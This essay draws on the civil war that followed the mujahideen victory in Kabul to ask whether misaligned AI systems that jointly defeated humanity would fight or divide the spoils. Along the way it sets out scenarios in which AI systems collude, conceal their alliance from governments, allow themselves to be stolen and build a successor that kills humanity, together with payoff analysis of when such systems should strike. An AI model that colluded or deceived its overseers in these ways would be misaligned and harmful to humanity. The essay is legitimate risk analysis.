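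Where the victors fight probably affects how much harm the war does more than the number of factions. Kabul, Mogadishu and N'Djamena all suffered badly because factions armed with artillery fought for control of a populated city. Somalia's civil war also blocked food supplies and helped cause a famine that killed some 200,000 people or more in 1991 and 1992. In Libya, where the factions had oil money and smaller forces, six years of intermittent war killed thousands of people, far fewer than died in Somalia in a single year.

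The most destructive war between former allies began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Laurent Kabila took power in 1997 at the head of a rebel coalition, but Rwandan troops had done much of the fighting. When he ordered them to leave in 1998, the Rwandan and Ugandan governments backed a new rebellion. Some estimates put deaths from the resulting war in the millions, mostly from disease and hunger. *Theorizing the Influence of Wartime Legacies on Political Stability after Rebel Victories* (Wedgwood Young, 2023) contrasts the Congo with the steadier regimes in Cuba and Uganda, and traces the difference to how rebels dealt with civilians during the war and how decisive and costly their victory was. Kabila had won quickly, largely with foreign troops, and had little of his own to govern with.

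A united victory is not necessarily less deadly, because many people may die before it is won. Mason cites figures by the political scientist Caroline Hartzell, who found an average of about 171,000 battle deaths in civil wars that ended in military victory and 87,000 in those that ended in a negotiated settlement. Some of that gap must come from the kinds of war that end in victory, but anyone who would let a war continue until one side wins has to count the deaths in the meantime.

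United victors can also kill on a scale that quarrelling ones rarely reach. The Khmer Rouge took Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and faced no rival army in the country. Between 1.5 and 2 million people, around a fifth or more of the population, died under their rule from execution, starvation and overwork. By their own count, the Chinese Communists, who won their civil war in 1949 as a single disciplined party, executed more than 700,000 people in one campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" in the early 1950s. Both movements used a level of control that Kabul's factions lacked.

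Afghanistan itself later had a united victory, when the Taliban took Kabul as one organisation on 15 August 2021, with almost no fighting in the city. Their leaders have disagreed, but no rival Taliban army has formed. When Mehdi Mujahid, a Hazara Taliban commander, rebelled in the northern district of Balkhab in 2022, the Taliban defeated him within weeks and later killed him. Far fewer Afghans have died in fighting than in the years before the takeover. Despite a promised amnesty, the UN mission recorded more than 200 killings of former officials and soldiers over the first two years. The Taliban also closed secondary schools to girls and shut women out of most paid work, and no other armed faction was left in Kabul to stop them.

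## What the Afghan case can say about scenarios with several misaligned AI systems

In Chad, Somalia and Afghanistan, rebels who had jointly defeated a government then fought each other for the capital. Some writers on AI risk expect a similar war among misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In their scenario, several such systems cooperate against humanity, because humans could shut all of them down, and then fight each other for control of what is left.

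The argument that misaligned AI systems would fight each other usually assumes that their goals can never be fully satisfied. A system that maximizes paper clips and one that maximizes pencils would each have a use for all the world's resources, so neither would be safe while the other existed. Even two versions of one program could come into conflict if an update had slightly changed the goal.

Each system also has to decide when to attack. Its chance of defeating humanity may grow as it learns and gathers resources, but so may the number of rivals it would have to beat afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one system exists today, that it has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity, that this chance doubles every year, and that all surviving systems would have equal chances in a later war among themselves. If the number of systems grows by half each year, waiting six years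 raises the system's chance of winning both conflicts to about 5.6 per cent. If the number triples each year, the same wait cuts that chance below 0.1 per cent, so the system should attack at once. An alliance could still make waiting worthwhile, because systems that pooled their knowledge might grow stronger faster than new rivals appeared.

### The gain from striking first

Such an alliance would last until victory only if its members did not attack each other earlier. One informal version of the argument uses the payoffs below, which are best read as each system's percentage chance of ending up in control, with A's payoff first in each cell.

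| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| A strikes | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by striking and 50 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 20 by striking and 10 by waiting. Striking is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both strike and get 20 when they could have had 50. When both strike, there is a 60 per cent chance that neither ends up in control, which presumably includes the cases where humans survive.

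The result depends on very small differences. If a system that strikes alone gets 49 instead of 51, A does better to wait as long as B waits too. Mutual waiting is then stable, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual striking is stable as well, because nobody wants to be the only one who waited. A therefore has to judge how likely B is to wait, and the answer it needs depends on the reward for striking alone:

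| Payoff for striking alone | Waiting is better if the other will wait with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 51 | No probability is high enough |
| 49 | 91 per cent |
| 40 | 50 per cent |
| 30 | 33 per cent |

At 49, peace is possible but very fragile. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses a game of the same form to model the choice between limited and total war. With his numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

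Massoud's behaviour outside Kabul in April 1992 looks more like the game with 49 than the one with 51. He was apparently willing to wait only while he believed Hekmatyar would wait too.

### Two scenarios that end in a deal

The best-known detailed scenarios do not end in a war among the AI systems. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and have somewhat different goals. They agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its own country's military to build automated weapons. In 2029 they propose a treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two systems' goals, though both governments believe it will serve their countries.

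*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has more competitors. An American system called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies with the leading Chinese system, later called Deep-2. A third system, Elara-3, is aligned and works for the American government. The two misaligned allies estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they threaten war and then negotiate. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Here too the systems build a Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. The scenario describes the durability of such a deal as hard to predict, and it follows the peaceful branch largely because that was easier to model.

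AI Futures Project does not mention Afghanistan. Goldstein does draw on military history, but his examples of how wars start come from elsewhere, including the First World War and the Six Day War. Anyone who wants to argue from Kabul to AI therefore has to supply the steps. The argument needs four premises:

1. Only a common enemy holds the alliance together.
2. No member can defeat all the others.
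3. Nobody can enforce a division of the gains.
4. Fighting pays better than dividing, at least for some members.

If one of these is false for AI systems, the Afghan war is a much weaker guide to what they would do.

### Is a common enemy all they share?

The mujahideen fit this premise well, since they were a coalition held together by opposition to a common enemy, and those in the Hazarajat fought each other once the government had gone.

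AI systems could have more in common than the Afghan factions did. Developers often derive many systems from one underlying model, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, suggests that these systems may find it easier to reason about one another. But understanding one another would not mean that they shared goals. Hekmatyar and Rabbani came out of the same student movement and still became rivals.

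It would help more if the systems' goals conflicted less. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the misaligned systems care little about Earth, which Elara-3 most wants to protect, so each side can give up something it values less. Afghanistan had a rough equivalent in commanders such as Ismail Khan, who wanted to rule Herat and stayed out of the fighting in Kabul. No such trade would be possible if each system wanted everything, as in the story of the paper clips and pencils.

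Allies can also make themselves dependent on each other. Agent-4 trades research insights to its Chinese partner for computing power, and the two run as a single organisation with copies of both in every part. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can. The mujahideen parties kept separate troops, territory and supply lines, so a leader who changed sides usually took a working army with him. AI systems that had fully merged would find it harder to separate.

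### Would one system dominate?

In April 1992 no faction could defeat the others, and the front lines in Kabul hardly moved for long periods afterward. But a rough balance among AI systems might last only weeks.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility in *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one superintelligent system or several would shape the future. In their basic model, the first powerful system wins alone if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the next system's lag plus the time that system needs to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, in any unit, a single winner is almost certain. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent.

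Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, partly because a cyberattacker needs only one weakness the defender has missed. They also expect the lag to be longer than the attack. Either condition alone would produce a single winner in their model. If they are right, the Afghan comparison fails because one system would defeat its rivals before they could become serious partners or opponents. More developers at the frontier would shorten the lag and make several survivors more likely. AI Futures Project assumes that the leading company's two American rivals start only a month behind it.

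A dominant system would probably prevent a long war among the victors, as the strongest factions did in Ethiopia and Syria. But neither the weaker systems nor the humans could rely on its promises.

### Could AI systems enforce a division?

The Afghan evidence supports this premise more strongly than the others. Nobody enforced the Peshawar or Islamabad accords, and the same factions did not fight over Kabul again after 2001, when American aircraft could have punished whoever attacked. It may also be the premise most likely to fail for AI systems, which might overcome the commitment problem in ways that human leaders cannot.

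Massoud had to guess Hekmatyar's intentions, but one program can read another. In theory, this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. If one submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the other can do no better than submit the same program. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), these early solutions are brittle because they depend on exact matches, and later work has made them more flexible.

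In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read strategic programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 short programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and revealing class names were removed, and 84 per cent when every name was scrambled. When models wrote programs to play against each other, some cooperated and others tried to exploit their opponents. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote feints into their code, but this did not give them a large advantage.

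Neural networks, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as opaque, are much harder to read than a page of code because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets around this by working out how its own mind functions and rewriting much of it as readable code. Even then, a system that inspected a rival's program would need to know that the rival was running that same program everywhere. Openness also has dangers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* cites research in which the ability to simulate other agents left agents worse off by making new threats possible.

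AI systems could also sign contracts that software carries out. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) paired each of six language models with a copy of itself in a board game where players often had to pay for each other's moves. When promises to pay were not binding, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of them, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 to 94 per cent across models. With contracts written as code, the average joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

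On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached their goals in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract, and 46 per cent when the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it. Wyse and colleagues found that players relied too heavily on the ordinary-language contracts and made too few further trades.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points, in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under each arrangement.

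| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | Nearest equivalent in Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter, no help | 7 per cent | None, since the leaders had known each other for years |
| Changing partners, with records of their past behaviour | 23 to 32 per cent | The leaders' reputations for breaking agreements |
| Repeated encounters with the same partner | 59 per cent | Years of dealings among the same few men |
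| A mediator that acts for everyone who delegates to it | 70 per cent | None; UN envoys could only advise |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80 per cent | None; the accords had no enforcement |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switched to the models that scored best. Cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to about 2 per cent without any mechanism. The results are good evidence that purely selfish systems can cooperate when they have the right institutions, and more capable models may do even better.

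But the experimenters supplied those institutions. Their software made the payments, and no model could bribe it, hack it or switch it off. AI systems that had just defeated humanity together would have to build an enforcer themselves while each was strong enough to attack the others. Repeated encounters needed no such software, because a betrayed player could retaliate in the next round. But a system that loses a war for control may never be able to retaliate, so its rivals have much less reason not to betray it.

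Consensus-1 is the most ambitious answer to this problem, because the rivals build the enforcer together and then hand over their computers to it. *AI 2027* explains that betrayal would be risky because, once Consensus-1 runs 30 per cent of each side's computers, a side that breaks the deal has to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of its opponent's. Hiding computers does not help much, because Consensus-1 will search for them.

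This protection grows as the handover proceeds, so it is weakest at the start, when almost all the computers still run the old systems. The Islamabad Accord had a similar weakness, because its ceasefire broke down before the parties had given up their heavy weapons. In AI Futures Project's version, the systems get through this stage by persuading governments to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months and to accept intrusive surveillance. Both scenarios also assume that the systems can give Consensus-1 exactly the goals they want, which human researchers have not learned to do. Even in the story, Consensus-1's designers are not entirely sure they have succeeded.

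*AI-2027 Response* finds the cooperation between the American and Chinese systems implausible because their power is very unequal and negotiating would be difficult. It adds that Agent-4 might hesitate to create its own successor without strong guarantees that the successor would share its goals. Agent-4 would have even more reason to hesitate over a successor designed jointly with a rival.

*Multi-Agent Risks* accepts that advanced AI systems might find new ways to make commitments and be transparent, but says many of the existing results are theoretical. It also warns that systems could use commitments to make threats. An Afghan faction leader able to make binding promises could also have committed himself to shelling Kabul until he became president.

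### Does fighting pay better than dividing?

Goldstein observes that "most conflicts do not end in war". War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two AI systems have equal chances of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80, so both would do better under any division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

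He gives two main reasons why such bargains fail. The sides may disagree about who would win, or they may face a commitment problem because their relative power is changing. In the same example, suppose one system will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. It could then expect 72 per cent from fighting, so its rival would get at most 28 per cent in any later deal. The rival would do better to fight now, when it can expect 40 per cent, even though both would gain from a permanent equal split.

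Goldstein is writing about war between AI and humanity, which he considers relatively likely for these reasons. Much of his argument about power also applies between AI systems, because their abilities may grow suddenly as developers train them on more data with more computing power, or as they improve themselves. His argument about misjudged odds applies less clearly, since two AI systems might be much better at assessing each other than humans are at assessing either of them. But they would also have no earlier wars to learn from.

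The Afghan record only partly supports the premise that a faction can gain by fighting its rivals. Most of the leaders who fought over Kabul lost by it, but Hekmatyar's rockets did win him the offer of the premiership. The claim to govern Afghanistan was harder to divide than territory or money, since foreign governments recognised only one capital. Misaligned AI systems could divide computing power and outer space more easily, but they may not be able to divide an advantage in building the next generation of AI, because whichever system has it can soon take the rest.

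*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if confrontation pays for even one of several advanced AI systems, some conflict is unavoidable. The conjecture is unproven, and a coalition might be strong enough to deter a system that stood to gain from confrontation. But the fighting in Kabul shows how much damage one party that prefers war can do. Hekmatyar rejected a government that most of the other Sunni leaders had accepted, and the whole city came under fire.

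### Would the prospect of infighting prevent an alliance?

After years of feuding between Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami, hardly anyone could have expected the mujahideen factions to share power peacefully, but this did not prevent their victory. Najibullah's government still broke up from within, which did not require the factions to trust each other or even act together. Similarly, several misaligned AI systems that each weakened human institutions for their own purposes could do as much harm as a formal alliance.

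Rivalry among the mujahideen probably delayed their victory, since it hampered their attacks and let Najibullah make separate deals with some of their commanders. Rivalry among misaligned AI systems might also give humans more time, because one system could expose another to earn humans' trust. Several systems might even help humans against whichever one was closest to taking over.

Humans would benefit most if the allies fought each other before they had won. In the game with 51, the alliance breaks up at that stage. Fear of newer rivals could also push weak systems into early attacks that fail and alert everyone to the danger. But humans can't rely on either. The mujahideen saved most of their fighting with each other until after Najibullah's fall, and a capable AI system would understand the reasons to wait at least as well as they did. The systems in AI Futures Project's scenario hide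 their alliance from both governments for this reason.

### Would infighting after the victory help humans?

Fighting among the victors killed many thousands of Kabul's residents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see the same danger in a long war among superintelligent systems, where humanity could become a "civilian casualty". Such a war could destroy power stations, farmland or the atmosphere, killing people whom none of the systems was trying to harm.

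They still tentatively judge that several powerful systems would be safer for humanity than one. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably not be on humanity's side, whereas about a tenth of a large number of systems would be. Humans might also join a coalition, as small countries do, even if most of its members did not share their values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that frequent conflict among the systems could reverse this judgement.

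Their first reason does not apply when all the victors are misaligned, and the second requires humans to have something to offer. Afghan civilians had a little to offer, because the factions needed recruits, taxes and workers. Massoud's government also set up a commission on Afshar after pressure from Shia leaders whose support it wanted. AI systems with their own robots and factories might need nothing from people. In AI Futures Project's scenario, humans have not yet lost, and they keep Earth and a quarter of space because Elara-3 is on their side and the United States still has the most computing power.

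Peace among the victors would not save humans either. The two systems in *AI 2027* settle their differences without fighting, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.
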